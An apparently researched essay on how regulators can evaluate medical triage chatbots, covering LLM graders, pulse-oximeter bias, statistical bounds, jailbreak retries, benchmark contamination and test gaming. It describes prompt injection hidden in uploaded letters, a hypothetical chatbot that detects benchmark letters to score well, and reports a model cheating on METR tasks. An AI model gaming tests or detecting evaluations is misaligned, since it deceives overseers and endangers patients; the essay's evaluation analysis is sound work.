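Physicians are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as graders, which the FDA may accept if they are independent. Overall, their agreement with physicians looks respectable. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared Gemma-4-31B with the HealthBench physicians using macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. The model scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 when judged against each other. The Chinese-language clinical reasoning benchmark reports a much higher 0.930 for its automated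 grader, but that grader had to match the majority vote of three physicians, which is easier than matching each physician's individual opinion. Its agreement was lower on how models applied evidence.

A grader's rate of agreement with physicians can be misleading. In the HealthBench data, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that approved everything would agree with 77% of their judgments, though its macro F1 would be only about 0.43. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore checked separately how often five candidate graders recognized the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. This is the figure to ask for when assessing safety, because a lenient grader lets dangerous answers through.

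AI graders also have biases that people mostly don't share. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that they may favor their own answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how models from the same family can share blind spots and so inflate each other's scores. It also reports that graders sometimes invent flaws, and that small changes in their instructions can change how strictly they mark.

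Using several graders may not fix this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five AI graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the graders improved agreement only slightly. It recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion. That seems right for a premarket submission, since a grader that judges tone very well but urgency poorly could still have a good average.

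The choice of grader also affects whether scores are comparable. *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, on criteria written for individual conversations, but stricter on general criteria. No single correction could therefore convert one set of scores into the other, so a shared benchmark has to use the same grader and version as well as the same cases.

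Kelly and colleagues used a model from a second company to audit the answers their AI grader had marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3% as possibly correct. The audit did not cover answers marked right. This gap is minor in a general test but matters more in a safety test, where wrongly approved answers are the ones that could hurt someone.

### The pulse oximeter

The pulse oximeter shows how a product can pass an accepted test and still fail some of its users. The test compares the device's readings with blood samples. If $S_i$ is a reading and $R_i$ is the oxygen saturation in the matching blood sample, the error over $n$ pairs is

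$$A_{rms}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i-R_i)^2}.$$

The FDA's 2013 guidance set a limit of 3 percentage points, and a 2017 international standard allowed 4. According to the news site Medical Brief, the FDA's older recommendations called for only 10 participants, 15% of them with dark skin, which is one or two people.

Hospital data published in 2020 showed that oximeters missed low blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. When oximeters at the University of Michigan Hospital read 92% to 96%, blood samples showed a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Staff use these readings to decide who needs oxygen, so a reading that is too high can delay treatment.

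A device could pass the test even if it is less accurate for dark-skinned people. Suppose its error is 2 points in eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points in two dark-skinned ones, with equal numbers of readings from each person. The combined error is $\sqrt{(8\times 4+2\times 25)/10}$, or about 2.9 points, so the device passes. The formula also squares the errors, so it treats a reading that is too high and hides a lack of oxygen the same as one that is too low and causes a false alarm.

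*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters on groups of at least 24 healthy adults. Twenty-eight met the 2017 international limit, and 11 of the 34 overestimated oxygen more in people with darker skin. At least five devices therefore met the limit despite this bias.

Even a small average bias can matter a lot near a threshold. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, studied five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin. The home scheme told patients to seek help if their reading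 was 94% or below. When the true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. The results may not fully apply to home use, since patients on ventilators differ from people at home, but the direction of the error is hard to dispute.

The FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021, commissioned studies, and convened expert panels in 2022 and 2024. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and at least 3,000 pairs of readings. Manufacturers would also have to show that performance doesn't differ unacceptably by skin tone. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could pass without significant changes. In the test of 34 oximeters, only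 one met the criteria that researchers expected the FDA to set, although more passed with larger groups. In October 2026, Taylor reported that finalizing the guidance was still a second-tier priority.

The main accuracy study would still use healthy adults. The FDA's reason is that a laboratory study can cover a wider range of oxygen levels than hospital records are likely to. But the new test would mostly correct the known fault, and would provide less evidence about accuracy in very sick patients.

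A chatbot benchmark's average can hide a high failure rate in one group of patients in the same way. Suppose 20 of the 400 cases are worded as people with limited English would write them, and the chatbot under-triages 6 of those and 6 of the other 380. Its overall failure rate is 3%, but its rate for people with limited English is 30%. The 30% is imprecise because it comes from only 20 cases, but a reviewer who saw only the average wouldn't know to ask for more of them.

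### Shared tests and private ones

A flawed shared test may still be better than the tests manufacturers would design for themselves. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that benchmarks make models easy to compare, but that researchers increasingly consider knowledge-based benchmarks insufficient for judging clinical readiness.

The oximeter case mostly supports the reply. Because the method and the limits were public, outside researchers could test 34 devices with the same procedure and show where the procedure failed. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, researchers found that few manufacturers had tested for skin-tone bias and concluded that voluntary guidance alone was not enough.

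Requiring every chatbot maker to run the same 400 cases would also prevent any of them from getting a more favorable test sample than its competitors. Oximeter makers still recruit their own volunteers, and might get a favorable group by luck or by choice. In the test of 34 oximeters, 18 could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included in the analysis.

The argument against a shared test is that it can lead a whole industry to miss the same problems. If the official method requires only two dark-skinned volunteers, a company that recruits fifty spends more money and risks finding a problem that its competitors don't have to report. Private tests would at least miss different problems, though regulators and patients might never learn which ones.

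On balance, a shared test seems better as a minimum requirement, as long as manufacturers report results by patient group and regulators don't treat a pass as proof of safety. It also needs someone with the authority to change it quickly. Almost six years after the 2020 findings, the FDA had not finalized its new oximeter test, and AI models change much faster than oximeters.

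## What a finite test can prove

Suppose the triage chatbot passes all 400 cases in the benchmark. From that result, we can easily calculate an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail on further cases of the same kind. It's much harder to infer how it would perform against an attacker who retries or invents a new attack.

### No failures in n trials

Let $p$ be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate, called the 95% upper bound, solves

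$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when colleagues report no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication could still have a true complication rate of 5%.

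The last column of the table assumes that the true rate equals the upper bound and that an attacker makes 100 independent attempts.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 53% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 29,800 | 0.01% | 1% |

A perfect score on 400 cases supports a failure rate below 0.75%. If only 20 of those cases are worded as people with limited English would write them, the failure rate on cases worded that way could still be almost 14%, despite the perfect score.

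If the limit is a 2% failure rate, a chatbot could fail 8 of the 400 cases and appear to comply. But it could fail no more than 3 to show with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 2%. An acceptance criterion should therefore state whether the limit applies to the observed failure rate or to its upper confidence bound.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result, meaning one with no failures, favors a safe product over an unsafe one. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, if the unsafe product fails 1% of the time and the safe one 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times more likely from the safe one, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times more likely. Kaur judged eight evaluation suites by this standard and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small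 for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Attackers who try again

All these bounds apply to a single attempt. After 299 clean trials, an attack could still work up to about 1% of the time. At a 1% rate, the formula for repeated attempts gives a probability of $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, that the attack succeeds at least once in 100 tries. To bound that probability below 1%, the manufacturer would need about 29,800 clean trials.

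The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. Suppose two chatbots both have an average failure rate of 1% across 400 cases. One fails 1% of the time on every case, while the other always fails on the same 4 cases and never on the rest. Making 100 attempts per case would break about 63% of the cases for the first chatbot but only 1% for the second.

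Real models fall between these extremes. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the chance of success vary from request to request. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is small if many requests are very hard to break. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, making ten times as many attempts would reduce the number of unbroken requests to about 40% of what it was. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract (their introduction gives 1.25).

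*EvalSafetyGap* also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen. A manufacturer that reported only first attempts would have misidentified the more dangerous attack. The paper therefore recommends fixing the number of attempts before the evaluation and reporting intermediate results, so that nobody can pick a flattering stopping point afterward.

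Running each test case only a few times can miss many failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts on two small models, 5 times each in a short run and then 150 times each in a separate long run. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe responses at nearly the same rate in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts with no unsafe responses in the short run, 16.0% had at least one in the long run. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 3.8%.

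### Prompts from the same template

Benchmark developers often write a few templates and fill in the details by computer. A developer might insert each of 30 hidden instructions into 100 different letters, making 3,000 prompts. If the chatbot resists an instruction in one letter, it will probably resist it in the next, so the second letter adds less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-template correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if prompts from the same template fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With $m$ prompts per template, $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

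$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, and the 3,000 prompts are worth about 144. If all of them come out clean, the upper bound is roughly 2%, not 0.1%.

Adding more letters per template barely helps. With 1,000 per template, the benchmark would have 30,000 prompts but be equivalent to only 149 independent ones, and adding more letters could never raise that number above 150. Using 60 templates with 50 letters each would keep the total at 3,000 prompts but make them equivalent to about 278 independent ones. The 400-case benchmark has the same problem if it uses 20 techniques with 20 documents each. At a correlation of 0.2, it is equivalent to about 83 independent cases, and a perfect score supports a failure rate below about 3.5% instead of 0.75%.

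The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a manufacturer can't check it from a perfect score because there are no failures to examine for clustering. The manufacturer would have to estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the chatbot or from a competitor that did worse.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapted a standard correction for clustered results to language models. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of software for comparing evaluations, margins of error that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as wide as the ones evaluators typically report.

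### Attacks that nobody listed

The rule of three supports a conclusion about untested cases only if the tested cases were drawn at random from the same population. Developers use the attack techniques they have read about or thought of, which are not a random sample, and there is no complete list of attacks from which to draw one.

A chatbot with a filter that recognizes only the benchmark's 20 techniques would pass all 400 cases and might fail against every new technique. A chatbot that resists hidden instructions in general would produce the same results, so no calculation based on those results could distinguish the two. An average over listed attacks is therefore compatible with any failure rate on unlisted ones.

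An evaluator can still make a narrower claim about the attacks a particular program generates. Suppose the program builds each attack by combining techniques, wordings and medical conditions at random. If 299 of these attacks all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the program's attacks would succeed. This claim doesn't cover attacks made in other ways, which a real attacker may use.

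Kaur argues that a skilled attack team can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. In an invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a chatbot, that result is as informative as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response when the aim is to separate a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of product, its failure is no evidence of safety. This is a good reason to ask a penetration testing firm how often its methods have broken products known to be safe or unsafe, though few firms could answer for clinical chatbots.

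### What certified robustness proves

For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can cover every attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes one such method. The evaluator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label the classifier gives most often. A small change to the original image can shift the label counts only slightly, so it can't change the result if the most common label has a large enough lead.

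Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes and $p_B$ an upper bound on any other label's share. The label is then guaranteed not to change for any alteration smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Since the evaluator estimates the vote shares from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than complete certainty.

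The guaranteed size is usually small. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the winning label gets 90% of the votes and another gets 10%. Then $R$ is about 0.32. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 grayscale image, that is a change of 0.14% of the brightness range per pixel. The attack that Gabriel and Yusuf used on chest X-rays allowed 2.1% per pixel, about 15 times as much. More noise can increase $R$, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

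The method can't certify any larger region from the same vote shares, so the guarantee does not extend to an image from a different scanner or one with a line of text added. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, so a classifier that calls a melanoma benign can be certified to give the same wrong label when the image changes slightly.

Certification currently offers little for the triage chatbot. The proof requires a measure of how far an input has moved, and nobody has a useful one for letters. It would have to treat a harmless font change as small and an added sentence of hidden instructions as something the chatbot should resist. Certification suits image classifiers better, and a manufacturer could reasonably submit it as evidence of robustness to tiny pixel changes if it also tested for everything else.

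### Reusing the same test

Suppose that instead of testing the chatbot once, its manufacturer builds 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 5%, runs them all on the 400 cases and submits the best. If the versions fail independently, the best one will typically fail about 3% of the cases, by luck alone. Versions of one product usually share many failures, which makes the effect smaller.

A statistician can correct for testing 20 versions if the manufacturer chose them all before testing. More often, the manufacturer looks at the score, adjusts the product and tests again. Each new version then depends partly on chance features of those 400 cases, and the usual correction no longer works.

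*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes the reusable holdout, a way to limit overfitting to a test set. The developer can use a training set freely but can access a separate test set only through an algorithm. For each query, the algorithm compares performance on the two sets. If the results are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the test-set result with random noise added. Either way, the developer learns very little about individual test cases and so has little to overfit to.

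The theoretical guarantee is that, with $n$ independent test cases, the algorithm can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the developer overfits no more than about $n^2$ times.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for competitions. The algorithm releases a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants can't exploit tiny fluctuations. After $k$ submissions to a test set of $n$ cases, the error in the best score is at most of the order of $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions can therefore make the worst-case error ten times as large on an ordinary leaderboard, but only about 1.4 times as large with the Ladder.

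This guarantee is too weak for a device with a 2% limit. Blum and Hardt's full bound requires tens of millions of test cases to keep the error within 1 percentage point over 1,000 submissions. The bound describes the worst case, and the Ladder did much better in their experiments. It kept the bias small under a simulated attack. On real submissions to a competition hosted by the company Kaggle, its results were statistically indistinguishable from the official ones.

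The Ladder tracks a participant's best submission, but a regulator needs the score of the version on sale, which may be worse. A participant can also get extra feedback by using several accounts, and a device company could do the same by submitting through subsidiaries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

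Neither method can protect an open benchmark. Both work by controlling what the manufacturer learns from the test set, but a manufacturer that has downloaded the 400 cases and their answers can score its own system privately as often as it likes.

### Repeated tests of medical classifiers

FDA scientists have studied this problem because good medical test sets are expensive, and manufacturers want to reuse them when they update a product. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) simulated developers who repeatedly adjusted a classifier and tested it on the same cases. The classifier overfitted even when the developer saw only an overall score. The reusable holdout substantially reduced the overfitting but made the reported scores slightly less certain.

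In 2021, Gossmann and colleagues published a version of the method for AUROC, the usual measure for diagnostic classifiers. Their code, DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC*, adjusts five types of classifier over 30 rounds on one test set and includes an experiment on detecting bleeding in head CT scans. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that simple reuse of the test set substantially inflated the measured AUROC.

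In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues at the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, gave the developer only a yes or no for each update. In one simulation, the developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tried 50 changes on 100 test cases. Testing each change separately, with a 10% chance of error each time, led to at least one wrong approval in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

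Even yes-or-no answers leak information. Over $T$ tests, a developer could follow many different paths, which together involve $2^T-1$ possible comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 10% error allowance among all these comparisons, which makes each test very strict. Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead pass the allowance from each approved change on to later tests and account for the similarity between successive versions. Their methods kept the chance of any wrong approval to 10%. In a second simulation, with 800 cases and 15 mostly good updates, the simplest correction approved an average of two updates, while their best method approved 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order on a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care.

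This is probably the most useful reuse method for a regulator, because regulators already approve or reject updates. But it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the patients who will use the product. It could control the error from repeated testing on ordinary triage cases, but for attacks it would control only the error on the attacks in the test set.

### Evidence that reuse does little harm

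Some evidence suggests that these worries are exaggerated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image test sets that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They collected new photographs from the same sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could. They then ran a wide range of existing classifiers on the new sets.

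Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If developers had been tuning their classifiers to the old photographs, the gains on the new sets should have been smaller than those on the old ones.

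"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that its new photographs were slightly harder than the original ones. When the new set included only the photographs whose labels people agreed on most, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set. Changing the selection rule alone moved average accuracy by about 14 points, although every photograph had a correct label. The paper acknowledges that it can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's score by the same amount.

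*Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, a review of radiology benchmarks, cites similar findings by Roelofs and colleagues, who saw few signs of serious overfitting on Kaggle. It still advises organizers to limit the number of runs or vary the cases, which seems a sensible precaution.

### Why attacks and regulation may be different

The image results are reassuring about rankings, but a regulator needs to know whether a product meets a fixed limit. A classifier that fell from 83% to 72% on the new ImageNet photographs could still rank near the top but fail an 80% acceptance criterion. The 11-point drop matters to the regulator whether it came from overfitting or harder photographs.

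Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test set did so little harm. Researchers may have counted only clear improvements, much as the Ladder does, and the classifiers that normal training produced may have been too similar for choosing among them to exploit the test set. Neither reason would apply to the maker of a triage chatbot. The maker needs to get below the limit only once, and it can get a high score more directly by adding a filter for the exact phrases in the published letters, or by licensing a model that has trained on them, than by picking the best of many versions.

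Attackers adapt to defenses, so a score on last year's attacks can become outdated even if no manufacturer has misused the test.

Unlike entrants in academic competitions, manufacturers are banned from making false declarations of conformity, but the ban wouldn't stop a manufacturer from running a public test 50 times before submitting the final version.

To look for tuning, an evaluator could follow the design that Recht and colleagues used, writing a new batch of letters by the same procedure and running several chatbots on both batches. If all of them did worse by a similar amount, the new letters would probably be harder. If one chatbot's failure rate rose from 1% to 12% while the others' barely changed, its maker may have tuned it to the original letters.

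## Recorded cases of gaming tests

The maker of a triage chatbot could get a misleadingly good score on the 400 cases by accident, by lawful effort or by fraud. The AI company that supplies the model might have unknowingly collected the cases from the internet and trained on them. The maker might have legally built a filter around the published letters, or it might have invented the results. Penalties for false statements don't deter a company that doesn't know its model trained on the test, and a laboratory could still invent results for fresh cases without running them.

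| Way of gaming a test | Usual status | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | Accident, occasionally deliberate | New items |
| Tuning to known attack types | Lawful | Unfamiliar attacks, and a count of harm to ordinary users |
| Submitting many variants and reporting the best | Lawful unless the rules forbid it | A record of every run |
| Testing a configuration that is not sold | Lawful or fraudulent, depending on what the company discloses | Tests of the product as customers get it |
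| Choosing a lenient tester | Lawful | Fixed scoring rules, or a tester the company doesn't choose |
| Falsifying data | Fraud | Raw records, independent reruns and penalties |

### Training on the test

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs that it has memorized test questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models only the answer choices of public medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best two models reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. On average, models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest.

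This suggests memorization but doesn't prove it. A good model can sometimes infer a question from four distinctive drug names, and easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Even if memorization explained the whole 7.4-point difference on about 27% of the questions, it would add only 2 points to the overall score, though the true figure could be higher if models have also memorized questions they can't reconstruct. Two points is small for a comparison of models, but it would let a chatbot with a true failure rate of 4% meet a 2% limit.

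Deliberate contamination has a much larger effect. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analyzed models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correction for differences in difficulty, these models scored 18.7 points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on both versions. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

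As with the rebuilt image test sets, a stable ranking does little to reassure a regulator with a fixed limit. If every chatbot on the market had learned the 400 cases, they could all pass and their ranking might not change. The paraphrase check can also fail. Xiao and Cheng found that it did not detect training on paraphrased test questions until the comparison included newly written ones. A reviewer who only reworded the 400 letters could therefore miss a manufacturer that had trained its model on reworded letters.

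Public test questions spread quickly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, reports that 10% of the questions from a 2024 US mathematics competition appeared in a January 2025 web crawl.

A product that can search the web may find a test's answers online even if it never trained on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, recorded every page that an AI research agent opened while it answered medical questions. The agent retrieved pages that gave the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams, but to only 34 of the 1,273 questions from MedQA, the US licensing set. Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, so exposure depends on the product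 as well as the test. Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%.

An evaluator could switch off web search during the test, but if the chatbot customers use can search, the evaluator would be testing a different product. Blocking only the pages that contain the benchmark seems better, provided somebody keeps the list of blocked pages up to date.

Secrecy would not have prevented all of this. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five routes by which answers can reach a model, and argue that a private test set closes only one. For instance, if the university group had based its cases on published case reports, a model could have learned the diagnoses from those reports without seeing the test cases. Publication caused much of the contamination described here, but it also allowed researchers to measure it, because they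 need the question to check whether a model remembers it.

### Tuning to the listed attacks

Developers can also improve a score by training on material that merely resembles the test. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

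LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and an AI judge, so the gain does not show how real users would vote. That is a fair defense of the leaderboard, but using ArenaHard makes the experiment more relevant to a regulator, because an open adversarial benchmark is also a small, fixed set of items.

Defenses against attacks show the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used new attacks to break defenses that had done well in their developers' own tests. They could write these attacks because the developers had published the defenses.

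Tuning a medical product to the listed attacks can leave new attacks unblocked, and it can also cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose again that hidden text appears in 1 of every 10,000 uploads and works 30% of the time, so the attack succeeds in 3 of every 100,000 sessions. The chatbot's maker adds a filter that deletes any sentence that looks like an instruction, and the attack success rate on the benchmark falls from 30% to zero. But genuine discharge letters contain many instructions, such as "return to the emergency department at once if the pain comes back". If deleting one of these makes the chatbot's advice dangerously less urgent in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, the filter causes harm in 10 of every 100,000 sessions while preventing a successful attack in only 3.

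If attacks became ten times as common, the filter would protect 30 sessions and be worth having. The benchmark score is the same at both attack rates, so it can't show which rate patients face.

Refusing to read suspicious documents carries a similar risk. A patient uploads a letter that mentions recent heart surgery, and the chatbot declines to open it and asks for a typed description. The patient types that they feel a little breathless, and the chatbot suggests an appointment in the next few days. Running clean copies of the 400 letters might not reveal this problem if those copies contain no instructions. The evaluator needs genuine letters with urgent instructions, and should count a refusal as a failure if it leads to unsafe advice.

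### Many variants, one published score

Singh and colleagues' main finding was that companies could privately test model variants on Chatbot Arena and release the one that scored highest, while the Arena did not publish the other variants' scores. Between January and March 2025, before Meta released its Llama 4 models, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the benefit of submitting several variants. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Their simulation is less useful because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

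LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that any developer could submit variants. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

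Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena is probably right that the effect is smaller than the simulation suggests. But the overlapping margins don't refute the criticism, because a company that tests many models and reports only the best score is exploiting random variation, which occurs even between identical models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the operators didn't address this point in their first replies.

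Fresh votes correct lucky scores on the Arena because new users keep bringing new questions. A fixed set of 400 cases gets no new questions, so waiting does not correct a lucky score, and the statistical corrections described earlier require an honest count of the attempts.

Openness helped to expose the practice. The researchers combined public voting records with data they had collected themselves, and anyone could enter a model. The Arena hindered them by not releasing the private variants' scores. An open benchmark that manufacturers run in-house would be worse in this respect, because no one outside the company would have a record of the unsuccessful runs.

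### Testing something other than the product

Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the Arena in April 2025, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation, which is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users got. Users could notice the mismatch because they could see the ranking and try the released model.

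Volkswagen committed fraud by installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected tests using inputs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

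A predictable test procedure therefore made the cheating possible. Routine government checks of cars already in use had missed it, but researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, federal and California regulators then investigated, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained the software. A week after issuing its formal notice, the EPA told carmakers that it might require extra tests to look for such software.

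A chatbot could detect a public benchmark far more easily than a car can detect a laboratory test. It would only have to compare each uploaded letter with the 400 published ones, and could then send the matches to a slower, more careful model. An evaluator could catch this by changing a few words in each letter, or by testing the product through an ordinary customer account with unpublished letters.

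Carmakers' official fuel figures can be far from real-world values even without anything as blatant as Volkswagen's software. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, an ICCT report by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), compares official and real-world emissions of carbon dioxide, which depend directly on the fuel a car burns. In the EU, real-world emissions exceeded the official value by 4% on average for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. Under that test, on-board fuel meters showed a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers' own fuel logs give a smaller gap of 11% to 12%, but it is also growing.

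Some of this gap would exist without gaming, because no laboratory test can match everyone's driving. Plug-in hybrids' average emissions on the road were about five times the official value in 2023, mainly because the test assumes people drive on electricity much more than they do. But carmakers have also optimized for the test, and Autovista24's *Fuel consumption figures still higher than claimed* suggests that closer scrutiny of real-world performance may have deterred them from optimizing further.

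A fraud prosecution would not fix a gap like this. The EU replaced the test and then required meters in new cars. The meters gave Díaz and colleagues data from about 8 million vehicles. The official values were public, so drivers and researchers could compare them with their own measurements. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to the meters would be having clinicians review real conversations after release, although they can miss hidden text.

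### Lenient scoring and systems that cheat

Even when a company tests the right product honestly, its result depends on who scores it. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a person would need. The model cheated on some tasks. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, though the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

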